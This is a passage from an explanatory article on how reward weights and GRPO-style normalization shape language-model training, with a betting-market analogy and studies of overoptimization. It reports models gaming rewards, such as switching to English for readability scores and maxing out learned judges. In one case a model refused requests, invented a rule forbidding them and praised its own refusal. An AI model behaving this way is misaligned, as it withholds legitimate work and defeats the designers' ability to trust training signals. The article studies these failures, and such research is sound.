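3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean total from each answer's total.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the totals spread around their mean. This gives the answer's advantage.
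5. It makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, with larger changes for larger advantages.

In one line, A = (R − mean) / standard deviation. Suppose the invented chatbot reward has weights of 0.6 for correctness, 0.1 for length and 0.3 for politeness, and the model gives four answers that are all correct:

| Answer | Correctness | Length | Politeness | R | R minus mean | Advantage |
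|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −1.26 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.63 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.26 |

Correctness has the largest weight but no influence here, because every answer is correct and subtracting the mean removes any reward that all the answers receive. Correctness would also have no influence if no answer were correct.

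### How spread affects influence

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives the correlation between each part of the reward and the advantage in a large group. If the parts vary independently, each one's correlation is its standard deviation after weighting, divided by the standard deviation of the total. Suppose two parts have equal weights but standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.1 within the group. The total has a standard deviation of √(0.16 + 0.01), or about 0.41, so the correlations are 0.97 and 0.24.

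The same formula leads to a convenient measure of a part's share of the learning signal:

share = covariance of the weighted part with the total / variance of the total

The shares always add up to 100%. In the example with equal weights, they are 94% and 6%. In the table above, politeness has a share of 90%, length 10% and correctness 0%.

Ichihara and colleagues saw the effect of unequal spread when they trained small models to translate, using one score for accuracy and another for readability. In the Japanese task, the readability score varied more than the accuracy score. A model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by writing in English, which scored 0.99 for readability. In the Chinese task, training with GRPO raised the proportion of outputs that weren't in Chinese from 14.7% to 68.7%.

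### What dividing by the standard deviation removes

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example with two answers and a reward made of two pass-or-fail parts. If one answer fails both parts and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the other passes both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO turns both pairs into −0.71 and 0.71 (or −1 and 1, depending on the standard deviation formula), so an answer gets no more credit for passing both parts than for passing one.

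Within a group, the division leaves the relative weights of the reward's parts unchanged, because it scales every answer by the same amount. But it can change them across prompts. Suppose half the chatbot's answers to one prompt are right and all are equally polite, while all its answers to another are right but only half are polite. The better and worse answers' totals differ by 0.6 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. After the division, the better answers have an advantage of 1 and the worse ones −1 in both groups. A point of politeness on the second prompt now counts as much as a point of correctness on the first, although its written weight is half as large.

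The division can also remove most of the effect of a large penalty. In the earlier driving example, a finished trip earns 1, staying parked earns 0, and the crash penalty of 99,999 allows one crash in 100,000 trips. Each group contains four trips and four decisions to stay parked. If no trip crashes, each has an advantage of 1, for a total push of +4 toward driving. If one trip crashes, it has an advantage of about −2.65 and the other three have about 0.38 each, for a total of about −1.5. Between two and three groups with a crash therefore cancel one group without a crash. If the algorithm only subtracted the mean, one group with a crash would cancel about 25,000 crash-free groups, which contain 100,000 trips and so match the rate the designer chose.

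A crash penalty of 50 would produce almost the same advantages as one of 99,999. In a group of G answers, no advantage can be below −√(G − 1), however large the penalty. Larger groups relax this limit, but the penalty would have its intended effect only if groups were large enough to contain crashes regularly.

### Overconfident forecasts

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found a similar distortion in trained models. GRPO produced very overconfident forecasts of yes-or-no events even though the reward was the logarithmic score, which should favor honest forecasts.

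Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half the forecasts in a group say 70% while the other half say 90%. If the event happens, the 90% forecasts score 0.25 higher. If it doesn't, they score 1.10 lower. The honest 70% forecasts therefore do better by 0.15 on average. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns both gaps into 2. The 90% forecasts are then ahead by 2 in 70% of cases and behind by 2 in the other 30%, so they lead by 0.8 on average. Training favors exaggerated forecasts here because the division removes the larger penalty for being badly wrong.

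Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. GRPO pushed the forecasts to 1% or 99%, the most extreme values allowed. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a language model, to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in cells.

| Task | Method | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
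| Artificial questions | GRPO | 0.239 | 75% |
| Artificial questions | GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% |
| Gene experiments | GRPO | 0.292 | 67% |
| Gene experiments | GRPO without the division | 0.036 | 68% |

Accuracy barely changed, so a designer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Models trained with PPO and RLOO, two other algorithms that don't divide by the group's standard deviation, were also well calibrated. Bereket and Leskovec calculated that GRPO has the same bias with the Brier score, but they didn't train a model with that score.

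The effect depends on all the forecasts in a group being scored against the same outcome. When a model instead states its confidence in its own answers, as in Damani and colleagues' experiments, a group can contain both right and wrong answers. The same division applies to both, which should weaken the bias, though it could still arise on questions where all the answers agree.

### Removing the division

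The obvious fix is to subtract the mean and skip the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this because the division amplifies noise in finely graded rewards. It also multiplies quality and diversity scores instead of adding them, so that a difference in scale can't make one dominate.

Removing the division has worked less well when rewards are added together. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, using a format score of 0 or 1 and a correctness score between −3 and 3. The model used the correct format in 76% of its outputs with ordinary GRPO, but in none without the division. One likely reason is that the division had boosted the format score on prompts where correctness didn't vary, which kept the much wider correctness scale from dominating. In Ichihara and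 colleagues' Chinese translation task, 70.7% of outputs were in other languages after the division was removed, slightly more than with ordinary GRPO.

### Normalizing each part separately

GDPO, which Liu and colleagues at Nvidia proposed in January 2026, divides each part by its own standard deviation before adding:

A = w₁ × (r₁ − mean₁) / sd₁ + w₂ × (r₂ − mean₂) / sd₂ + …

It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more parts to the reward doesn't make the updates larger. In the two-answer example, an answer that earns both parts of the reward now gets twice the advantage of one that earns a single part.

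Liu and colleagues also argue that GDPO can distinguish answers with equal totals, but their example doesn't show this when the weights are equal. In it, three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one part of the reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. These scores are exact opposites, so with equal weights they still cancel after normalization.

Under GDPO, a designer should also set a part's importance through its weight rather than the size of its scores. GDPO divides each part by its standard deviation before applying the weights, which cancels any multiplier inside the part. Scoring a crash as −99,999 instead of −50 therefore makes no difference, but changing the weight on the crash part does.

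In the tool-calling task, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs. Liu and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B to solve mathematics problems in no more than 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a set of competition problems, the model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. It had scored 29.8% before training, but 91.5% of its answers were over the limit. After GDPO, 6.5% were. GDPO's advantage was less consistent for two larger models, which did slightly better with GRPO on some tests.

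MO-GRPO (2025) normalizes the parts within each group in the same way but without the later rescaling. In the Chinese translation task, it reduced outputs in other languages to 5.6%. A judge model rated its translations above the original model's 71.7% of the time, compared with 33.2% for GRPO. Correcting the reward also produced much of this gain. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for text that wasn't in Chinese, GRPO's figure rose to 71.5% and MO-GRPO's to 74.0%. In the Japanese task, scaling each part once with statistics from earlier data worked almost as well as normalizing it in every group.

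Ichihara and colleagues note that equal influence is a poor choice when priorities differ, as with safety and style, and suggest adding weights after normalization. Equal influence can also prevent learning when rewards conflict. In their test with one reward that favored longer answers and another that discouraged them, MO-GRPO left both scores about where they had started.

### When per-part normalization fails

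Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports that a similar method, also called GDPO but separate from Nvidia's, failed on a search agent. The reward had five parts: answer quality, support from sources, cost, redundancy and a penalty for actions. Verma tried four versions that normalized parts separately, and none beat a single combined reward in which behavior counted only to the extent that the answer was correct.

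Verma gives two reasons. First, the reward parts were correlated, since an agent that searched well also tended to find better support and spend more, so normalizing them separately created updates that partly canceled. Second, making behavior depend on correctness had already set the priorities. In the notes, Verma also blames dilution. Normalization gives minor parts the same spread as answer quality, so answer quality supplies less of the signal unless the weights compensate.

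These runs are weak evidence against per-part normalization in general, because Verma records no best score for two of the versions and a third ran out of memory. But Liu and colleagues also found that conditioning one part of the reward on another worked better than changing its weight. With a correctness weight of 1, reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the proportion of overlong AIME answers by no more than 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it. Their explanation is that the model learned the length target first at any of the larger weights because it was much easier than the mathematics.

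In the next experiment, only correct answers received the length reward. With GDPO, a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the length weight then steadily increased the number of overlong answers, as a designer would expect.

### Weights that change during training

Once the model has mastered a part of the reward, that part can become almost useless for learning. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows that normalizing each part separately can then amplify noise. In its example, a part the model has nearly mastered varies by only 0.05, but normalization turns that into 1.41. A real difference in the other part becomes 1.73, and the noise is large enough to reverse the order of two answers.

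Stage-aware weighting (SAW) sets each part's weight in proportion to its standard deviation divided by its mean across the batch. For a pass-or-fail part with success rate p, this ratio is √((1 − p)/p), so a part that succeeds 10% of the time gets nine times the weight of one that succeeds 90% of the time. However, the ratio depends on where the scale starts. Adding 1 to every score on the part with the 10% success rate reduces its ratio from 3 to about 0.27, even though the differences between the answers' scores stay the same.

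Adding SAW to GRPO raised tool-calling accuracy slightly, from 32.6% to 33.5% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 36.3% to 36.4% for a 3-billion-parameter one. It added less than 3% to training time.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, propose a different rule, SA-MRPO. It normalizes each part as GDPO does, then multiplies its weight by

(1 − s)^γ

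where s is how far the part's average score has risen from its minimum (0) toward its maximum (1), and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. With γ at 0.5, a format score at 99% of its maximum keeps a tenth of its weight, while a correctness score at 36% keeps four-fifths. Wang and colleagues compared the methods on mathematics problems with rewards for correctness and short answers:

| Method | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
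|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% ± 0.7 | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% ± 1.0 | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% ± 1.7 | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% ± 2.1 | 856 |

Only SA-MRPO had higher average accuracy than the original model, but these are averages of two or three training runs, so its lead over SAW could be chance. The GRPO run also had an extra format reward and a KL penalty, which makes its low score hard to interpret.

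Both rules move weight toward unfinished parts whether or not the designer considers them more important. In Wang and colleagues' coding experiment, SA-MRPO passed more tests than GDPO on three of four benchmarks, but its programs also more often failed to run on three of the four. A part can also have a low average because its scoring is faulty or its maximum is unreachable, and SA-MRPO would then keep giving it weight even though further training can't improve it.

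### Changing only the size of the updates

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted total but changes what GRPO divides it by. The variance of a total is the sum of the variances and covariances of its parts, so one part on a large scale can determine most of that variance. In the paper's three-part example, the variance of one part accounts for 91% of the sum. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations, which don't depend on scale, and divides by the square root of their sum.

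CorrGRPO makes each group's update larger or smaller without changing its direction, so a part of the reward that dominates the differences within a group still dominates them. It also doesn't distinguish a group with totals of 0 and 1 from a group with totals of 0 and 2, because the two parts are perfectly correlated in the second group, which doubles the divisor and cancels the larger reward. It does preserve most of the crash penalty in the driving example, because the size of the penalty no longer affects the divisor.

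Hu and colleagues report that a coding model with 7 billion parameters solved 24.1% of LeetCode problems when trained with CorrGRPO, compared with 16.2% with GDPO and 15.8% with GRPO. CorrGRPO also had the highest average score over four coding benchmarks at all four model sizes. They compared it with GDPO only on coding. On their other tasks, tool calling and resistance to malicious instructions, they showed an advantage only over GRPO.

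### What to log

A designer can measure effective weights from scores that training already computes by logging, for each part of the reward, the standard deviation of its weighted scores within each group and its share of the signal. With GRPO, the designer can average these shares over all groups whose total rewards vary, because dividing by each group's standard deviation gives those groups' advantages the same variance. With GDPO and similar methods, the calculation should use the parts after normalization and reweighting.

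These shares change as the model learns. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.6 and politeness 0.3, and all answers get the same length score. Suppose also that half the chatbot's answers to each prompt are polite, and that politeness varies independently of correctness. Correctness then has an 80% share when half the answers are right, but its share falls to 43% when 95% are right.

Each part's average score should appear beside its share to show why a share is zero. Either every answer earns the part, which is often harmless, or none does, and the model isn't learning the part at all.

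A share can also be negative. One example is the comparison between the right but curt answer from the first section and the wrong but gracious one, with weights of 0.4 for correctness, 0.2 for length and 0.4 for politeness. Correctness has a share of −333%, length 167% and politeness 267%, so training on that pair works against correctness. An average over many prompts can hide such cases, so the log should also count the groups in which an important part has a negative share.

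Scores alone may reveal a problem late. In Verma's failed runs, the number of search steps per task rose sharply about 15 training steps before the reward fell. Verma suggests treating a rise to 1.5 times the usual number as a warning, though that threshold is a rule of thumb from a few runs on one agent.

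## What limits the exploitation of a mispriced payoff

Researchers have known about the favorite-longshot bias since 1949, yet competition among bettors hasn't eliminated it. Several features of betting markets keep skilled bettors from profiting much from a known error. Most of those features have no counterpart in training.

### Errors smaller than the takeout

In a pool with takeout t, a horse with a share s of the money has odds of (1 − t)/s. If its true chance is p, a bet on it has a positive edge only when

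p / s > 1 / (1 − t)

With a takeout of 17%, a horse is worth backing only if its true chance of winning is more than 1/0.83, or about 1.2, times its share of the money bet. A horse with 10% of the money must therefore have a true chance above 12%. If its chance is 11%, the crowd has underrated it, but anyone who bets on it still loses money on average.

Takeout makes the error behind the favorite-longshot bias even harder to exploit. Pools don't take bets against a horse, so the only way to exploit an overbet longshot is to back all its rivals. Suppose a longshot has 2% of the money but only a 1% chance of winning. The crowd has overestimated its chance by a factor of two, but the other horses together have 98% of the money and a 99% chance. With a 17% takeout, backing them all in proportion to their shares returns an average of 0.83 × 0.99/0.98 = 0.84 per dollar bet, a loss of 16%.

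Bookmakers can misprice bets on purpose, as long as the error stays within their margin. In American football they usually set a point spread, a handicap meant to give both teams a roughly even chance. Bettors risk $110 to win $100, so they need to win 52.4% of their bets to break even. Levitt (2002), in *How Do Markets Function?*, examined 19,770 picks by 285 entrants in an online bookmaker's contest and found that 61% were on favorites. Over 21 seasons, favorites beat the spread in only 48.2% of games. Someone who always backed the underdog would have won about 51.8% of the time and still lost about 1% of the money risked.

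Levitt concludes that bookmakers distort the spread about as far as they can without making it profitable to simply bet against favorites. He estimates that this raises their gross profit by 23% compared with spreads that give each side an even chance. Betting against favorites playing away from home did win 53.3% of the time, a return of just under 2%, but the sample of 1,483 games is too small to show that the true rate was above the 52.4% needed to break even.

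### Small markets, risk and ignorance

Kalshi's fee is usually much smaller than a racetrack's takeout, and traders who posted their own offers paid no fee before May 2025. Those traders earned an average of 2.6% on contracts priced at 50 cents or more, often within days. Bürgi and colleagues give three possible reasons why others didn't compete the profit away.

One limit is that the markets are small. The median contract attracted $8,982 in total stakes over its life, and much less was available at any given moment. In the inflation market described earlier, a trader could buy only $33.60 worth of contracts at the best price of 32 cents before having to pay 33 cents. Someone trying to invest a large sum by posting offers would have to offer terms less favorable to themselves, and some offers would go unfilled.

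Risk is another limit. The standard deviation of the return on those contracts was 33%, nearly 13 times the average return. A trader would need about 640 independent contracts before the expected return was two standard deviations above zero. Bürgi and colleagues cite Paul Samuelson's argument that someone who would refuse one such gamble should also refuse a long series of them.

However, risk alone seems a weak explanation. A contract that costs 88 cents and has a 90.3% chance of winning has about the same average return and standard deviation, and a bettor following the Kelly rule would still bet on it but limit the stake to 19% of the bankroll.

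Finally, traders may not have known about the bias. Financial anomalies often fade after researchers publicize them, and Bürgi and colleagues want to see whether this one does. Decades of publicity haven't eliminated the bias at racetracks, probably because the takeout leaves informed bettors little to gain.

### Shrinking odds and restricted accounts

In a betting pool, exploiting an error also reduces it. In the earlier example of a $10,000 pool and a horse with a 20% chance of winning, the edge disappears after about $366 of new bets, whoever places them. Even a bettor with no competition who bets the most profitable amount makes only $16 on average. Some of the error remains, because the horse has about 16% of the money after that bet and would have only 18% after $366, still less than its 20% chance of winning.

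Bookmakers can't change the odds on bets they have already accepted, so they often restrict customers who seem too good at finding mispriced odds, as Kaunitz and colleagues discovered. In 2025, Britain's Gambling Commission collected data on almost 15 million betting accounts. *As the Commission focuses on account restrictions, caution is needed*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, reports that operators had restricted 643,779 of them (4.31%) for commercial reasons. About 47% of the restricted accounts were in profit, compared with 25% of all accounts. These figures imply that operators had restricted about 8% of the accounts in profit and 3% of the rest.

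Operators closed just over half of the restricted accounts. Almost 60% of the accounts with reduced stakes allowed no more than a tenth of the amount the customer wanted to bet, according to Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures*.

A customer's profit depends heavily on luck, so bookmakers have reason to look for other signs of skill, such as regularly getting better odds than those on offer when betting closes. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) reports, using data from licensed operators, that customers who consistently did this were more likely to have their betting limits reduced, while those who didn't were more likely to have them raised. The operators had limited only 0.64% of accounts, but about 70% of those could stake less than a quarter of the default maximum.

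Restrictions let a bookmaker keep offering mispriced odds to the public while shutting out many of the bettors who would exploit them. Such bettors may be rare. Levitt found that the contest entrants' results looked like coin tosses, and that success early in the season didn't predict success later. The entrants were probably fairly serious bettors, yet three-quarters of them picked favorites more often than underdogs.

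### What replaces these limits in training

A fixed reward function gives as much reward for the millionth copy of an exploit as for the first. The model risks no money and faces no maximum stake, so it can use the exploit in every answer. Each time, it gives up the reward it could have earned by answering differently.

GRPO, the training algorithm described in the previous section, stops pushing toward an exploit once every answer in a group uses it equally, because the advantages are then zero, but by then the exploit already dominates the answers. A designer could imitate pool odds by giving less reward to an approach that many answers in the group share, and rewards for diversity may have some of this effect. A designer can also change the reward after noticing an exploit, much as a bookmaker restricts an account.

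The nearest thing to a built-in cost is the KL penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, which is to maximize

average reward − β × KL

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term is the average, over the model's own outputs, of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives output y, and π_ref(y) is the probability under the reference model.

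Moving a small amount of probability to output y changes the objective at a rate of

r(y) − β × log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β

where r(y) is the output's reward. At the optimum this rate is the same for every output. Otherwise, moving probability from an output with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would improve the objective. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives the formula used earlier:

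π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

If the reward scores an output too high by e, the output's odds relative to any correctly scored output are exp(e/β) times what they should be. With e = 1 and β = 0.2, this factor is exp(5), or about 148.

Unlike the KL penalty, takeout sets a threshold below which a mispricing isn't worth exploiting. With a 17% takeout, a horse whose true chance is 1.1 times its share of the money isn't worth backing. Under a KL penalty with β at 0.2, an overpayment of only 0.02 still raises an output's relative odds by about 10%.

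The total penalty for adopting an exploit also has a ceiling, as long as the reference model gives the exploit some probability. If the reference model produces it once in 1,000 answers, using it every time incurs a penalty of 0.2 × log(1,000), or about 1.4 points of reward per answer. If the exploit's reward exceeds the average answer's by more than that, using it every time scores higher after the penalty than leaving the reference model unchanged.

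### The overoptimization curve

Under the formula, optimizing more strongly for the proxy reward can first raise the true value and then lower it. Suppose the reference model gives a useless answer 89.9% of the time, a good answer 10% of the time and an exploit 0.1% of the time. The good answer has a true value of 1, and the other two have a true value of 0. The proxy reward equals the true value for the useless and good answers but is 2 for the exploit.

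| β | Good answers | Exploits | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 3% | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 62% | 18% | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 39% | 58% | 1.56 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 2.00 | 0.005 |

The proxy reward keeps rising down the table, while the true value peaks and then collapses, a pattern called overoptimization. The best β in the table is 0.3, but the proxy column doesn't show this. Finding it requires a held-out measure of quality, and so does early stopping, which ends training near the peak.

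Not every faulty reward produces this curve. Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that distance from the reference model does not reliably indicate damage. A small change can concentrate probability on an exploit that was already fairly common, while a larger one may lead to outputs that the reward scores accurately.

The penalty doesn't distinguish exploits from improvements either, because it depends only on probabilities. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes this kind of training as an exponential tilt of the original model. The tilt improves quality when the learned reward is accurate but can amplify the reward's errors when it isn't.

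If an exploit and an honest answer earn the same reward, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so they keep the proportions they had in the reference model. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) shows that this can do harm. In one experiment, training was already making exploits rarer among the answers the checker accepted. Raising the weight on the KL penalty to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The paper concludes that the penalty helps only if the original mix of accepted answers is better than the one training would reach. In other runs without the penalty, training drove the share of exploits to 100%, so holding the model near its original mix could have helped there.

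### Measured results with penalties and early stopping

Gao and colleagues studied overoptimization in 2022 using a design that others still follow. A "gold standard" model replaces human judgment, and its ratings are used to train a second model, which supplies the reward. Researchers can then compare the two models' scores throughout training. Gao and colleagues found that the training reward kept rising after the gold-standard score began to fall, and that a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold-standard score.

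*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the same design with newer models. The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and the judges it trained had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. When judges gave scores without reasoning first, most models trained on those scores eventually earned the maximum of 9 from their own judge, while their gold-standard scores fell sharply. With larger judges, the gold-standard score generally peaked higher and fell later, but no judge prevented the fall.

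They then tried KL weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with the largest of these judges, and found similar reward hacking at every weight. This may be because even 0.1 is a weak penalty. If the formula applied directly to the judge's scores, scoring an output one point too high would multiply its relative odds by exp(10), or about 22,000. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes the exact figure. A much larger weight might have prevented the hacking, but it would also have restricted useful learning.

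Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that the penalty slows training and that some recent projects have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. They propose penalizing the squared size of the training gradient instead. This steers the model away from sharp peaks, where a small change in behavior causes a large change in reward. They argue that exploits often occur at such peaks, as when odd formatting gets a judge to accept a wrong answer.

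In experiments with learned reward models, rule-based mathematics rewards and a language model as judge, this method did better than a KL penalty. The experiments don't show that it prevents a model from settling in a region where the reward is wrong but flat. A badly chosen weight may well produce that kind of error, because it over-rewards similar answers by similar amounts. The method may therefore help less with badly chosen weights than with flaws that a judge fails to detect.

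Correcting the reward can make the KL penalty less necessary. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) uses a reference model to correct the reward and finds that this still reduces hacking when the KL weight is set to zero. But the default weight was only 0.001, so removing it was a small change, and the reference model still influences training through the corrected reward.

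### Why a quiet training run is weak evidence

Odds can be wrong without anyone exploiting them if the error is no larger than the bookmaker's takeout. Larger errors can also persist if the market is small or the bookmaker turns skilled customers away. Similarly, if no model has hacked a reward, its weights may be correct, or they may be wrong but the exploit takes too much effort or the model hasn't found it.

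A penalty that limits exploitation can stop doing so when a designer changes a setting for some other reason. In the overoptimization example, a designer might lower β from 0.3 to 0.2 to speed up learning, which would raise the share of exploits from 18% to 58% even though the reward hasn't changed.

Protection that depends on an optimizer's lack of skill can disappear with more training. When Liu and colleagues used judges that reasoned before scoring, the models' scores rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. One model had learned to refuse the request, invent a rule that forbade it and praise its own refusal, which it did in all 100 outputs the researchers inspected. The gold-standard judge also gave these outputs high scores, so its results would have given no reason to stop training. A designer who ended the run at step 600 would have had little reason to suspect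 that the reward could be exploited so effectively.

A training run that shows no problems should reassure a designer only to the extent that the run was likely to expose a fault. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 50% chance that the weights are seriously wrong, and a 30% chance that training would reveal such an error. If no problems appear, the chance of a serious error falls only to 0.35/0.85, or 41%. If training had a 95% chance of revealing the error, the same result would lower the chance to about 5%.

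## What trained AI systems have done with badly weighted rewards

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a well-known early case. An agent played Coast Runners, a boat-racing video game, and its designers wanted it to finish the race as quickly as possible. According to DeepMind (2020), the agent also got a shaping reward (a reward for steps on the way to a goal) for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to go in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly.

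Suppose a boat in a racing game earns 10 points for each block it hits, can hit three blocks by circling for ten seconds, and has up to five minutes to play. Circling the whole time earns 900 points. If a boat that races properly hits 20 blocks on the way, the reward for finishing has to exceed 700 points to make racing the better choice. In a ten-minute game, the reward has to exceed 1,600 points. The right weight on finishing therefore depends on how long the agent can keep circling, which a designer may not have considered.

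Potential-based shaping rewards avoid the problem. DeepMind notes that other shaping rewards can change the best policy. In a potential-based reward, each state has a number Φ, and moving from state s to state s′ earns Φ(s′) − Φ(s), ignoring any discount for delay. If Φ is the distance covered along the course, the boat earns 10 points for moving ten meters forward and loses 10 for moving ten meters back, so it earns nothing overall for circling back to where it started, however often it does so.

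### Nine faulty rewards in four simulations

A single anecdote can't show how common such failures are. In the study that supplied the classification of faulty rewards used earlier, Pan and colleagues wrote both a true reward and a faulty proxy for each task. They trained agents on the proxy and scored them on the true reward. They used four environments:

- In the traffic simulation, the agent controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, at a highway merge or a bottleneck.
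- In the pandemic simulation, it raises, lowers or keeps the level of social distancing each day, in a population modeled on Austin, Texas.
- In the glucose simulation, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes.
- In Riverraid, an Atari game, it flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies.

The paper's summary gives these results for the nine proxies:

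| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Kind of fault | True reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
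| Pandemic | Gives health too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalizes jerky movement too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

Only one of the four misweighted rewards did harm by this count, compared with four of the other five, but other results in the paper are less reassuring. That count mainly reflects what happened as Pan and colleagues made the networks larger. When they instead trained a Riverraid agent for longer on the misweighted reward, the true reward rose at first and then fell while the proxy kept rising. One author also labeled trained traffic policies as acceptable or problematic, based on each policy's true reward relative to the others. Among policies trained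 on misweighted rewards, 7 of 10 at the merge and 9 of 12 at the bottleneck were labeled problematic.

### Larger networks and finer control

Pan and colleagues varied the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In the traffic simulation, when the agent could set acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. In the pandemic simulation, more testing for infection gave the agent more accurate information, but it earned a similar proxy reward and slightly less true reward. These last two results each come from a single environment.

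In four of the nine cases, behavior changed abruptly at a certain network size. At the highway merge, smaller networks trained to maximize average speed let the self-driving car merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks kept the car waiting on the ramp, as in the earlier traffic example. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute.

Larger networks in the pandemic simulation tightened restrictions much earlier. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the true reward was lower because it also counted the political damage from imposing strict rules when the public could see few signs of infection.

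The earlier examples of sudden jumps came from changing a weight, but here the weights stayed fixed. A likely explanation is that a larger network can learn strategies that a smaller one can't, so the highest-scoring strategy it can learn is different. If so, a reward that worked well with one model might fail with a larger one, and the failure would be hard to predict from the smaller model's results.

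The glucose agent got worse gradually as its network grew. Larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units, but the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall. It would be the better treatment for a patient who cared only about health, so whether this counts as a failure depends on whose objective the designer adopts.

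A faulty reward can also be harmless. In the game Riverraid, one proxy reward encouraged the agent to stay alive and penalized it for shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks shot less but flew better, and earned points by surviving long enough to pass checkpoints. But some agents exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could stay alive without firing.

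### How well the warning signs worked

A moderately positive correlation between the proxy and true rewards is little protection against reward hacking, especially if the designer measures it before training has changed the agent's behavior. Pan and colleagues calculated this correlation over 30 runs of each agent, once very early in training and again when its proxy reward was highest. In most cases that involved reward hacking, the correlation was clearly positive both times, though lower after training. The pairs of proxy and true rewards with very high correlations avoided reward hacking.

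They also tested automatic detectors. Each detector compares a new policy with a trusted one, a small or medium-sized network whose behavior people have accepted. It measures how differently the two would act in the same situations, using either the average difference over a run or the gap between the largest and smallest differences. The score below is the chance that a detector ranks a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

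| Faulty reward | Policies (problematic) | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic merge, misweighting | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Traffic bottleneck, misweighting | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Traffic merge, scope | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Traffic merge, ontological | 23 (7) | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Pandemic, ontological | 13 (6) | 59.5% | 88.1% |

The average difference worked best on the two misweighted rewards, but those scores come from very few policies. With seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, there are only 21 pairs to rank, so a score of 81.0% means the detector ranked 17 correctly. Another measure in the paper combines the share of problematic policies caught with the share of flags that were correct. Its best value on the misweighted merge reward was 0.824, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten policies.

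### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

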